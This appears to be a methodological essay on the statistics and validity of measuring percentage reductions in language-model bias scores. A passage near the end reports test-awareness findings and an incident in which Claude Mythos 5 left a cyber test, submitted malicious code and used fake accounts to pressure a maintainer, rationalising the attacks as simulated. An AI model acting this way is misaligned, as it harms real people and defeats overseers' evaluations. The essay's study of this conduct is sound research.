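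With 100 decisions per arm, the interval for the absolute reduction of 9.8 percentage points runs from 0.3 to 19.3 points. This just excludes zero, while the interval for the relative reduction just includes it. Both formulas are approximations, and when a result is this close to the threshold, its statistical significance can depend on which formula the researchers choose.

If the bias score is an average instead of a share, the same method works with (SE₁/B₁)² + (SE₀/B₀)² under the square root. The method is unreliable if either score is close to zero compared with its standard error, and it can't be used with negative scores, which have no logarithm. In those cases it is better to report only the absolute reduction and its interval.

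### When 1,000 decisions count as 170

These intervals assume independent decisions, but repeated runs of one scenario resemble each other. The standard correction is the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two runs of the same scenario. The effective sample size is the number of decisions divided by the design effect. It equals the number of decisions if ρ is 0 and falls to the number of scenarios if ρ is 1.

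Suppose the 1,000 decisions per arm come from 20 scenarios with 50 runs each, and the correlation between runs of the same scenario (ρ) is 0.1. The design effect is then 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the 1,000 decisions give about as much information as 170 independent ones. The confidence interval for the 52% reduction widens from 40–62% to about 15–73%.

In AI testing, such corrections usually start from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger population of possible questions and adapts standard errors from the social sciences. On DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, the standard error that allowed for clustering was 3.05 times the naive one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which asks each maths question in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, which has about three questions per passage. These ratios imply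 a ρ of very roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively.

Repeated runs of an identical question can be even more strongly correlated. Arawjo ran benchmarks five times on several models and found a median correlation of about 0.75. With that value, the 1,000 decisions in the example would count as only 26 independent ones, and the interval would range from a doubling of the bias to an 89% reduction. Arawjo's benchmarks don't test decision-making bias, so researchers should estimate ρ from their own data.

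Clustering sometimes matters little. In *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026), which measured how further training changed accuracy, measurements of the same item had correlations (ρ) below 0.08, and correcting for them barely changed the intervals. But even a small ρ matters with many runs, because a ρ of 0.08 with 50 runs per scenario gives a design effect of 4.9.

### What pairing recovers

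The 15–73% interval is wider than necessary if both arms used the same 20 scenarios. Some scenarios probably provoke more loss-chasing than others both before and after the intervention. Comparing the arms within each scenario removes these shared differences. The interval narrows more when a scenario's rate before the intervention correlates more strongly with its rate afterwards.

| Decisions per arm | Relative reduction (95% interval) | Absolute reduction in points (95% interval) |
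|---|---|---|
| 100, independent | −1% to 77% | 0.3 to 19.3 |
| 1,000, independent | 40% to 62% | 6.8 to 12.8 |
| 20 scenarios × 50 runs, unpaired | 15% to 73% | 2.5 to 17.1 |
| Same, paired, correlation 0.5 | 25% to 70% | 4.2 to 15.4 |
| Same, paired, correlation 0.8 | 32% to 67% | 5.5 to 14.1 |

Pairing does no harm, but it helps little when an intervention works well in some scenarios and badly in others, because the rates before and after will then be only weakly correlated.

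Miller also recommends pairing, which reduces variance more than his worked example suggests. He assumes two models whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5, and says that pairing lowers the variance by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9. But his formula subtracts twice the covariance of 1/24, so the variance falls by half, to 1/12. With this correction, detecting a 3-point difference in his example takes about 727 questions instead of 969.

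Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. For example, a model's chances of answering a set of true-or-false questions correctly might be spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a temperature of zero, each chance becomes either 0 or 1. This removes the variation between runs but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. One run per question is then no more precise than at the normal temperature, and extra runs no longer improve precision.

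### Bootstrap or mixed model?

Instead of using a formula, researchers can estimate the interval by resampling. A bootstrap over scenarios works like this:

1. Draw 20 scenarios at random from the original 20, allowing repeats.
2. Keep all runs of each drawn scenario, in both arms.
3. Calculate the relative reduction.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

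This method handles both clustering and pairing, and it works for complicated scores with no simple formula. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) used it for 15 tasks with five attempts at each. The resulting intervals were typically about 1.5 times as wide as intervals that treated the attempts as independent. The paper still calls its intervals approximate, because 15 tasks are few, and treats them as descriptions of those tasks only.

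A bootstrap interval can be much too narrow when there are very few scenarios. Kraishan's five anchoring scenarios all showed a fall in bias, so any resample of them would too. The interval would therefore exclude zero, even though five scenarios that agree are only weak evidence.

A simpler method is often better. Researchers can average the runs of each scenario in each arm, subtract one average from the other, and calculate an ordinary confidence interval from the 20 differences. With so few scenarios, the multiplier should come from the t distribution, which allows for uncertainty in the standard error. The multiplier is 2.09 for 20 scenarios and 2.78 for five, compared with the usual 1.96. In Arawjo's simulations with continuous scores, t intervals for paired differences contained the true value 94.9% of the time with 15 items, though the rate fell to 86.7% in the worst case.

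A mixed model is more useful when several sources of variation overlap, such as scenarios, wordings and models, or when some scenarios have more runs than others. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues recommend mixed models for AI benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), partly because these models also estimate each item's difficulty.

The mixed model has to include the right terms. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six language models on 1,497 questions from 14 subjects. Its first analysis allowed for differences between subjects but not between questions, and gave a standard error of 0.0157 for the difference between two models. Adding a term for each question lowered it to 0.0130, close to the 0.0128 from a simple paired test. In a test of an intervention, the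 mixed model should also let the effect vary between scenarios. Otherwise the effect is treated as the same in every scenario, and the interval will be too narrow.

For yes-or-no outcomes, mixed models usually give odds ratios, which are easy to mistake for relative reductions. The odds are the number of biased answers divided by the number of unbiased ones. When the share of biased answers falls from 18.7% to 8.9%, the relative reduction is 52%, but the odds fall by 58%. The gap is larger for more common biases. If the share falls from 50% to 36%, the relative reduction is 28%, but the odds fall by 44%.

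### Small samples

Most of these intervals rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested how well the theorem works for small AI benchmarks. They simulated thousands of tests with known accuracies and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the standard 95% interval did so only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%.

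Wilson and Bayesian intervals did better. The Wilson interval uses a formula that keeps a sensible width near 0% and 100%. Bayesian intervals start from a neutral assumption about the true rate and update it with the data. For clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters reached the right coverage at every sample size. Miller's clustered standard errors were too small when there was little data.

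The difference is clearest when a bias seems to vanish. Suppose a model gives 10 biased answers out of 50 before an intervention and none out of 50 after it. The reduction is 100%, but the logarithm of zero is undefined, and the standard interval for the second rate has zero width. If the answers are independent and all rates are assumed equally likely beforehand, a Bayesian interval for the reduction runs from about 62% to almost 100%.

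Arawjo tested more methods for a software package called evalstats and agrees that researchers should avoid most bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. But he disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues about paired yes-or-no data, for which he prefers the Bonett–Price interval. This method adds a small constant to the counts before applying the usual formula. The table shows how often each 95% interval contained the true difference.

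| Paired items | Bootstrap, simulated data | Bootstrap, real benchmarks | Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues, simulated data | Bonett–Price, simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 62.9% | 83.0% | 98.6% | 99.2% |
| 30 | 76.4% | 91.0% | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| 50 | 82.8% | 93.5% | 97.3% | 97.5% |
| 100 | 88.6% | 95.5% | 95.7% | 96.7% |

Both preferred methods do well on average. Arawjo chose Bonett–Price because its worst case was better (91.7% against 89.0%) and it runs much faster. The bootstrap did considerably better on real benchmarks, reaching 95.5% with 100 items, than on his simulated data, which included deliberately extreme cases. It clearly failed on both with 15 or 30 items.

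The *evalci* package (Chandrahas, 2026) attaches a bootstrap interval to every paired comparison. This is reasonable for the benchmarks of several thousand questions that Chandrahas has in mind, but most bias studies have far fewer independent scenarios. Evalstats, by contrast, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

### How many decisions are enough?

Power is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no effect. For two shares, the number of independent decisions needed in each arm is roughly

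n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, where 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the power. Detecting a 25% fall, from 0.187 to about 0.140, takes about 980 decisions per arm. The table shows other cases.

| Biased answers at baseline | 10% fall | 25% fall | 50% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,560 | 240 | 55 |
| 18.7% | 6,550 | 980 | 210 |
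| 5% | 28,400 | 4,200 | 900 |

The required sample size rises steeply as the baseline rate of bias falls, so the same relative reduction is much harder to demonstrate in a model that rarely shows the bias.

Clustering raises the number of decisions needed further. With 50 runs per scenario and a ρ of 0.1, it rises from 980 to about 5,800, which takes 116 scenarios. With 10 runs per scenario, it rises only to about 1,860, but that takes 186 scenarios. Pairing lowers the requirement to 38 scenarios with 50 runs each if the correlation between a scenario's rates before and after is 0.8.

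An experiment that is too small can also exaggerate the effects it finds. Suppose an intervention reduces the bias by 25%, from 18.7% to about 14%, and researchers test it with 100 independent decisions per arm. Only about one such experiment in seven will give a statistically significant result. The measured reduction must be roughly 50% or more to be significant. If researchers publish only significant results, every published figure will be at least about twice the true effect, even if the calculations are correct.

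### Many comparisons

A study of eight biases has eight chances to find a reduction by luck. If none of the effects is real and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. Tests on the same scenarios are usually correlated, which tends to lower this chance somewhat. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and compared all six pairs. At least one comparison was significant in 19.2% of the simulations, whereas six independent tests would give 26%.

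The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. It lowered the false-alarm rate in the simulation to 4.2%. A single overall test for any difference between the models had a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. Holm's method is slightly less strict than Bonferroni's. It compares the smallest p-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect) with the Bonferroni threshold, then relaxes the threshold for each larger p-value. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient still, because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results instead of the chance of having any.

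Correcting for multiple comparisons also changes conclusions in real data. In Mandujano Reyes's comparison of six models, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and 3 afterwards. One of those three narrowly missed the threshold in the mixed model (p = 0.0034, cut-off 0.0033). Chandrahas reanalysed a published ranking of nine models on 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correction for all 36 possible comparisons, although each of these would have been significant if tested alone. Chandrahas had only the models' overall accuracies, so could not run paired tests, which would probably have detected more of the gaps.

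Choosing the best of several prompts raises the same problem. Arawjo compared eight prompts for sorting customer support messages, using random samples of 20 messages. Someone who picked the highest bar on a chart would have chosen an inferior prompt 43% of the time. In about 90% of samples, at least one of the 28 bootstrap intervals for the differences between prompts missed the true value, even after a correction for multiple comparisons. At least one corrected Bonett–Price interval missed in only 0.6% of samples, but these intervals were so wide that they ruled out the worst prompt just 3% of the time. With 80 messages, they ruled it out 97% of the time.

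### Deciding in advance

Corrections for multiple comparisons can't account for comparisons that researchers don't report. Researchers can try several baselines, scoring formulas and subsets of scenarios, then publish the combination with the largest reduction. Preregistration limits this. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) advises fixing in advance the unit of analysis, the correction for multiple comparisons and the rule for when to stop collecting data. The stopping rule is especially important with language models because researchers can easily add runs. If they keep adding runs until the result is significant, they will eventually get a significant result even when there is no effect.

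Preregistration still allows unplanned analyses if they are labelled. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) specified 28 comparisons in writing before testing the models on the main set of problems and marked the other 12 as exploratory. It corrected for multiple comparisons across all 40 tests and also separately across the planned 28. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) corrected its primary tests and reported the exploratory ones uncorrected. Either approach is acceptable if the paper doesn't present an exploratory result as its main finding.

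The study of mechanical problems also repeated some of its tests unchanged, which shows how much results can differ by chance. Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed problems in the first run and 8 in the second, but gave the same verdict on only 11 of the 18. Four rejections had become acceptances, and three acceptances had become rejections. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no data, compares only these two numbers. Four against three is no evidence of a change, though a paper that reported only the four new acceptances could make it look like one.

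### Replies that nobody can score

Some replies contain no usable answer, and the rule for handling them can affect the result more than sampling error does, as Lee and colleagues' gambling experiments showed. Suppose 187 of 1,000 baseline replies are biased. After the intervention, 89 of another 1,000 replies are biased, 861 are unbiased and 50 are uninterpretable.

| Treatment of the 50 replies | Biased share | Relative reduction |
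|---|---|---|
| Count as unbiased | 8.9% | 52% |
| Leave out | 9.4% | 50% |
| Count as biased | 13.9% | 26% |

Leaving out the missing answers assumes that they would have been like the others. That may be wrong if the intervention makes the model ramble in exactly the scenarios that used to trigger the bias. The range from 26% to 52% shows how much the result could depend on this assumption. It doesn't include the uncertainty measured by the confidence interval, which would widen the range at both ends.

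### When another model does the scoring

Researchers often ask a second language model to judge whether each answer is biased. Suppose the judge flags 90% of biased answers and 5% of unbiased ones. A true fall from 18.7% to 8.9% will appear as a fall from 20.9% to 12.6%, a relative reduction of 40% instead of 52%.

Errors that differ between the arms are worse, because they can create an apparent effect where none exists. An instruction to reason carefully may make answers longer and more measured, and the judge may then wrongly flag 1% of unbiased answers as biased instead of 5%. If the true share of biased answers stayed at 18.7%, the judge's scores would still show a 16% reduction.

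Checking that the judge usually agrees with people is not enough, because a judge can rank answers much as people do and still consistently favour one condition. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point ratings, the risk of false findings was highest when agreement on standard measures was 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually consider excellent. For yes-or-no judgements, closer agreement lowered the risk, but in one case false findings still occurred about 37% of the time at an agreement of 0.81.

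Arawjo also gives an example with real data. Six language models rated 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics. Their average ratings differed significantly between topics (p = 0.00019), and their agreement with human raters on a sample was 0.66, usually described as "substantial". But when trained human raters scored all the essays, there was no significant difference between topics (p = 0.47).

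The remedy is prediction-powered inference, which uses a random sample of human judgements to estimate and remove the judge's error. In its simplest form, the corrected rate is

judge's rate on all answers + (human rate − judge's rate) on the human-scored sample

With 30 human ratings per topic, the corrected test found no significant difference between the essays (p = 0.31). Across 300 random choices of which essays the humans rated, the test gave a false positive 5.0% of the time, which is the intended rate.

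The correction also shows how little a mediocre judge adds. If people score N_h of the N answers in an arm, the effective number of human judgements is

N_h / [1 − r²(1 − N_h/N)]

where r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. With 30 human judgements, 1,000 judged answers and an r² of 0.4, this comes to 49. An r² of 0.9 would raise it to about 240. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human judgements per condition, drawn at random, and none of them should come from the examples that researchers used to improve the judge.

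### Is the reduction large enough to matter?

A significant result only rules out an effect of exactly zero. With enough runs, researchers could show that a warning lowers a bias from 18.7% to 18.5%, which hardly anyone would care about. Researchers learn more if they choose the smallest worthwhile effect in advance, as Jhang did for anchoring, and compare the whole interval with it.

Suppose a reduction of less than 5 percentage points doesn't justify a longer prompt. With 1,000 independent decisions per arm, the interval for the absolute reduction is 6.8 to 12.8 points, entirely above that threshold. With 20 scenarios and no pairing, it is 2.5 to 17.1 points, so the reduction is still significantly different from zero but may be too small to matter. Pairing with a correlation of 0.8 raises the lower end to 5.5 points, just above the threshold.

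The same comparison prevents the opposite mistake of treating a non-significant result as proof that an intervention doesn't work. If the interval runs from −1 to 12 points, we can't yet tell whether the intervention works. To show that the effect is too small to matter in either direction, the whole interval has to lie between −5 and 5 points.

### A reporting checklist

Lin and Arawjo both provide checklists for studies of this kind. Combined with the calculations above, they suggest that a report of a percentage reduction should include:

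- the formula for the bias score, the exact model versions and settings, and the test dates
- the score in each arm, and the absolute and relative reductions with their intervals
- the number of scenarios, the runs per scenario and the correlation between runs
- the method used for the intervals, and whether it paired the arms by scenario
- the smallest effect that matters, the planned sample size and the stopping rule
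- every bias, model and intervention tested, with planned comparisons marked and the correction named
- the number of refusals and unusable replies in each arm, and the result under different ways of counting them
- for a model judge, its version and prompt, how people checked it, and the corrected result
- the prompts, raw replies and code.

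## Does a lower bias score mean better decisions?

A study could meet every point on that checklist and still tell us only about its own test. Before a lower bias score means better decisions, several more things have to be true:

- the score reflects the bias in its name
- the intervention changed that bias, and not something broader such as the willingness to take any risk
- the model kept its other abilities
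- the improvement also appears when people use the model for real decisions.

Huang and colleagues, who reduced bias scores by 26–32% by editing activations, published enough detail to check most of these conditions.

### Does the score reflect the bias?

Psychologists call this the question of construct validity, which *From Prompts to Constructs* defines as the accumulated evidence for interpreting a score in a particular way. If a model's estimate moves by 8 points after a piece of news, interpreting that measured shift as a bias requires separate evidence.

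Huang and colleagues tested three models from 2024 on four families of bias, using an existing set of questions for each.

| Family | Measure | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Size of the average shift after a trigger, in points | 4.3 | 7.7 | 2.7 |
| Information processing | Choices that depended on the order of two items | 30% | 56% | 66% |
| Social | Correct "cannot be determined" answers to ambiguous questions about people | 90.6% | 89.6% | 83.3% |
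| Response | First option chosen in opinion questions | 79.0% | 77.1% | 77.6% |

The judgement questions come from the benchmark of Malberg and colleagues. In one, a marketing manager estimates how likely a new line of eco-friendly cleaning products is to succeed. The version with the trigger adds that another company recently launched a similar line and increased its market share by 25%. The test counts the resulting shift in the estimate as bias, so a model that ignored the news would get a perfect score. But another company's success with a similar product is relevant evidence, and a sensible manager would probably raise the estimate a little.

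The response family has a different problem. Its main score is

1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

where p is how often the model picks the first option. The questions have between two and five options, so a model that ignored their order would pick the first one 36.8% of the time. That model would score only 0.74, while one that picked the first option half the time, which is too often, would score a perfect 1.

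This score also produced the study's most impressive result for a debiasing instruction, a rise of 40.5 points. However, in the published example, the prompt with the instruction also lists the answers in a different order. Suppose a model always answers that living standards will "get better", wherever that option appears. If "get better" comes first in the original question, the model scores 0. When the three options are shuffled, "get better" comes first a third of the time, so the model scores 0.67 even if the instruction had no effect.

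In the judgement family, similar instructions seemed to make the models worse. Accuracy fell by 4.4 points on average, but the results for individual biases varied widely.

| Bias | Accuracy without instruction | Accuracy with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition effect (selling winners too early and keeping losers too long) | 82.4% | 62.8% |
| Hyperbolic discounting (overvaluing immediate rewards) | 42.8% | 21.8% |
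| Mental accounting (treating money differently depending on its source or purpose) | 33.4% | 16.8% |
| Framing | 17.7% | 24.3% |
| Illusion of control | 16.5% | 24.2% |

"Accuracy" here is the share of answers that match the model's own answer to the version without the trigger. For the disposition effect, the share that didn't match more than doubled, from 17.6% to 37.2%. This is a good reason not to assume that a debiasing instruction is harmless. But as in Kraishan's test of anchoring, the answers used for comparison seem to come from prompts without the instruction, so accuracy would also fall if the instruction changed answers regardless of the trigger. The model's original answer may also have been wrong. The results therefore show that the instruction changed the models' judgement, but not necessarily that it made it worse.

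### What the edits cost

Huang and colleagues built their edits from the average difference in activations between prompts that encouraged a bias and prompts that discouraged it, a method similar to Walsh and Barkett's. They subtracted this difference at 31 strengths from 0 to 3, at three layers each of Llama and Qwen, with 100 questions per family. They did not edit GPT-4o-mini, because the method needs access to a model's internals.

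The abstract reports the 26–32% reduction alongside 25 ability tests on which Llama lost almost nothing, but the researchers ran those tests with weaker edits than the ones that produced the reduction.

| Model and family | Strength for the 26–32% result | Strength in the ability tests | Fall in bias score at the weaker strength | Average change in ability, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, judgement | 2.6 | 0.1 | 0.062 | +0.1 |
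| Llama, information processing | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.047 | +0.3 |
| Llama, social | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.087 | −0.9 |
| Llama, response | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.0 |
| Qwen, judgement | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0.135 | −19.0 |
| Qwen, information processing | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.128 | −10.8 |
| Qwen, social | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.143 | −0.3 |
| Qwen, response | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.151 | −1.1 |

At the weaker strength, Llama's bias falls by 9–17% of its starting level of 0.5 (Huang and colleagues report this as 5–9%). Either way, the fall is much smaller than the reduction reported in the abstract. We don't know how the strengths that produced the larger reduction would affect Llama's abilities.

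At the weaker strength, Qwen's bias scores fall by 26–30%, so the reductions and the losses in performance can be compared at the same strength. The edits against social and response biases lower performance by about a point or less. The edit against judgement biases lowers it by 19 points on average, including a fall of 50.5 points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. That fall makes this version of Qwen a poor choice for medical advice, even with a lower bias score.

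These averages may understate the damage, because a model that already scores zero on a test can't get worse. Both models scored 0% on one of the 25 tests before any edit, and Llama scored 3% on another, where guessing should give about 50%. Something was probably wrong with the way these tests ran.

The problem was most extreme in an earlier, coarser search. Strengths between 3 and 8 reduced the bias score to zero for every family in both models, a 100% reduction. The researchers also asked ten elementary questions, such as what the capital of France is. Accuracy fell from 100% to 6.7% at a strength of 0.5, and was zero at strengths of 1 and above. The bias scores of zero therefore reflect a lack of usable answers rather than better decisions.

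### Avoiding bad risks or avoiding all risks?

An intervention that leaves a model's abilities intact can still lower its bias score without improving its decisions, by making it give the same safe answer every time. *From Prompts to Constructs* describes a similar problem in tests of social understanding. Llama 2 70B did poorly on most of the tests but beat both people and GPT-4 at understanding a faux pas, where a character says something awkward without knowing an important fact. The model had a rigid tendency to answer that the character didn't know, which was the correct answer in those stories. When the researchers added stories that implied the character did know, the model failed to adjust.

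Tests of loss-chasing have the same weakness if every bet in them loses money on average. For example, a game might offer bets with an even chance of winning. In the losing version, a win pays 1.8 times the stake, so each dollar bet returns 90 cents on average. In the winning version, a win pays 2.2 times the stake, so each dollar returns $1.10 on average. The table shows four gamblers who start with $100 and can play ten rounds of each version.

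| Gambler | Raises bets after losses | Average result, losing game | Average result, winning game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never bets | No | $0 | $0 |
| Bets $10 every round | No | −$10 | +$10 |
| Bets $10, in the winning game only | No | $0 | +$10 |
| Bets $10, or $20 after a loss, in the winning game only | Yes | $0 | about +$14 |

Three of these gamblers have a perfect loss-chasing score, but only one can tell a good game from a bad one. The gambler who chases losses earns the most on average, because larger bets in a favourable game have a larger expected gain, but those bets also carry a larger risk of ruin. So average earnings can't replace the bias score, and researchers need to report both.

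Even in a game with favorable odds, taking more risk is not always better. A player who bets 30% of the balance in each of 100 rounds will end with about $1,900 on average, but a few very lucky players pull that average up. With 50 wins and 50 losses, the balance falls to about $9. Betting 8% each round, which is close to the share that gives the fastest long-run growth, would leave the player with about $151 after the same wins and losses.

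Researchers testing an intervention should therefore include cases where taking the risk is correct and report the two kinds of mistake separately. Here is an invented example of a warning that makes a model more cautious.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Bad risks the model takes | 40% | 10% |
| Good risks the model declines | 20% | 50% |
| All mistakes, if half the risks are bad | 30% | 30% |
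| All mistakes, if one risk in ten is bad | 22% | 46% |

The warning would reduce mistakes by 75% on a test with only bad risks. If half the risks are bad, the total number of mistakes stays the same, and if most are good, it more than doubles. The warning could still be worthwhile, because some mistakes do more harm than others. If taking a bad risk does three times as much harm as missing a good one, and half the risks are bad, the warning reduces the total harm by 43%.

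The good and bad risks should share the same story and differ only in the numbers that matter. Otherwise, a model could do well by refusing everything in a casino and accepting everything in an office. The same approach works for other biases:

- An anchoring test can include numbers that are relevant, such as a recent price for the same item, because a model that ignores every number isn't unbiased.
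- A test of sunk costs (continuing a project because of money already spent) can include projects that are still worth finishing.
- An overconfidence test can include easy questions, on which uniform hedging is a mistake.

### When the prompt looks like a test

A model may also behave differently in a test than elsewhere. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, varied how much a prompt looked like a test of gender bias. Six open models completed sentences and answered questions about people with physical attributes such as a moustache or long hair. Some prompts mentioned gender and some didn't. In two of the four task types, the researchers also compared prompts with and without an explicit instruction.

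The shift is how much probability moved between "he", "she" and "they". For example, if "he" falls from 60% to 30% and "they" rises from 20% to 50%, the shift is 0.3. The average shift was about 0.5 for most of the models. Mentioning gender had more effect than adding an instruction, except in Llama 3.1 8B. In all six models, prompts that looked more like a test led to more use of "they" and less of "he".

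Gao and Kreiss also reworded the prompts in two published tests of gender bias to make gender more prominent. The bias scores changed significantly and in some cases reversed direction. If the researchers had presented this rewording as an intervention, they could have reported a reduction in bias that might disappear in an ordinary conversation. But some of the new prompts also change the question, asking for the first "gendered pronoun" that comes to mind instead of the first word, so not all of the shift comes from the prompts looking like a test.

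This could have happened without the models recognising a test. Gao and Kreiss point out that discussions of gender bias probably use different language from the rest of the training data, and the models may simply have continued in the style of those discussions. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) reviews similar findings outside gender bias, where signs of a test made models more cautious, wordier or stricter about format without necessarily improving their work.

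A stronger possibility is that the model recognises it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses how often this happens in Anthropic's behavioural audits. A judge model rated each transcript from 1 to 10, and a rating of 6 or more meant that signs of awareness in the audited model's activations were connected to a specific choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 was rated 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. However, cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

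A bias score can depend on how often a model recognises that it is being tested and how much its answers change when it does. Suppose a model gives biased answers 40% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test and 10% of the time when it does. If it recognises 32% of tests, its bias score is 30.4%. A newer, otherwise identical model that recognises 43% of tests would score 27.1%, which is 11% lower. A warning that mentions cognitive biases could make the test much more obvious. If it raised recognition to 80%, the original model's score would fall to 16%, a 47% reduction. In all three cases, the model would still give biased answers 40% of the time in situations it doesn't recognise as tests.

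An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how hard it is to separate better conduct from awareness. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but the test also allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

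Newer Claude models attacked less often when AISI recreated the situation, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested explains the drop in attacks. Both factors may have contributed.

Models don't always behave better when they think they're being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by reasoning, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. In a simulated replication of other security incidents, Anthropic found that newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the setting was simulated. A model in a gambling test might likewise bet more recklessly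 because the money isn't real, and the test would then exaggerate its loss-chasing. In Bose's conformity experiments, naming the famous study also made one model look more biased.

Few experiments on anchoring or loss-chasing seem to vary the cues that a scenario is a test, but the design is simple. Researchers could present the scenarios once as an obvious test and once as part of ordinary work, each time with and without the intervention. If the intervention lowers the bias score by 20 points in the obvious test and by 5 points in the ordinary work, most of the reduction depends on the setting. It is important to assign the cues at random. Comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't could mislead, because the scenarios that look most artificial may differ in other ways too.

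### From test scores to real decisions

Huang and colleagues have some evidence of external validity, the extent to which a result holds beyond the study that produced it. They calculated their edits from 80% of the question templates, and the effect on the remaining 20% differed by at most 0.22 percentage points. But the held-out templates came from the same benchmarks, so this shows only that the effect carries over to similar questions, and a bank or hospital would need to know much more.

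Direct evidence that bias scores predict decisions in everyday use seems to be missing. The nearest evidence in *From Prompts to Constructs* comes from personality tests, and it is mixed:

- When chatbots filled in personality questionnaires, their scores mostly had little to do with how users perceived them, except for agreeableness.
- In simulations of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, models with instructions to be highly agreeable refused to continue much earlier than models without any assigned personality.
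- A test based on word associations did better, with a correlation above 0.85 between its scores and the sentiment of the text that the models wrote.

The word-association test measured something close to the behaviour it predicted, and bias tests might predict decisions better if their tasks resembled the model's actual work. Asking a model what it would do is probably not close enough. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often carried out attacks in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

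A noisy bias score also can't predict behaviour well. A score's reliability is the share of its variation that isn't random error. Its correlation with a measure of behaviour can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability, even if behaviour is measured without error. With a reliability of 0.40, the highest possible correlation is √0.40, or about 0.63.

Even a strong correlation across models between lower bias scores and better decisions wouldn't show that lowering a model's score improves its decisions. More capable models might have lower scores and also make better decisions, for reasons that a one-line warning doesn't affect. Similarly, when a drug improves a blood test result, medical researchers still have to find out whether patients live longer.

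The equivalent for a language model is to test the intervention on real cases. A bank could give old loan applications to the model with and without the intervention and compare its recommendations with what happened. But the bank only knows whether people repaid if it lent them money, so if the new version recommends loans to people the bank rejected, the bank can't check whether it was right. A trial that randomly assigned new applications to the two versions, with staff checking the recommendations, would provide some of the missing outcomes. It would also show whether staff follow the model's advice, since better recommendations only improve decisions if they do.

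### Uses for a narrow result

Few researchers can run such a trial for every prompt they try, but a narrow test is still useful. To compare two warnings about anchoring, a researcher needs a test that treats both fairly, but it doesn't have to represent every decision made in a bank. For example, Huang and colleagues' bias score has clear flaws, but it was good enough to show, in a comparison with random edits, that the learned directions added little.

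Developers can also use a narrow test to catch changes that make a model worse. If a developer runs the same 200 scenarios on every version and the share of biased answers jumps from 10% to 25%, someone should investigate, even if nobody knows how the score relates to customers' losses. This works only as long as the developer doesn't train the model on those scenarios. Gao and Kreiss describe how developers tend to improve a model's results on each new bias test without necessarily fixing the wider problem.

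A high bias score is often more informative than a low one. A model can get a low score because it is cautious about everything, recognises the test or no longer gives usable answers. A high score can also be misleading, but people can at least examine the specific answers that produced it. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence of a problem, even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.
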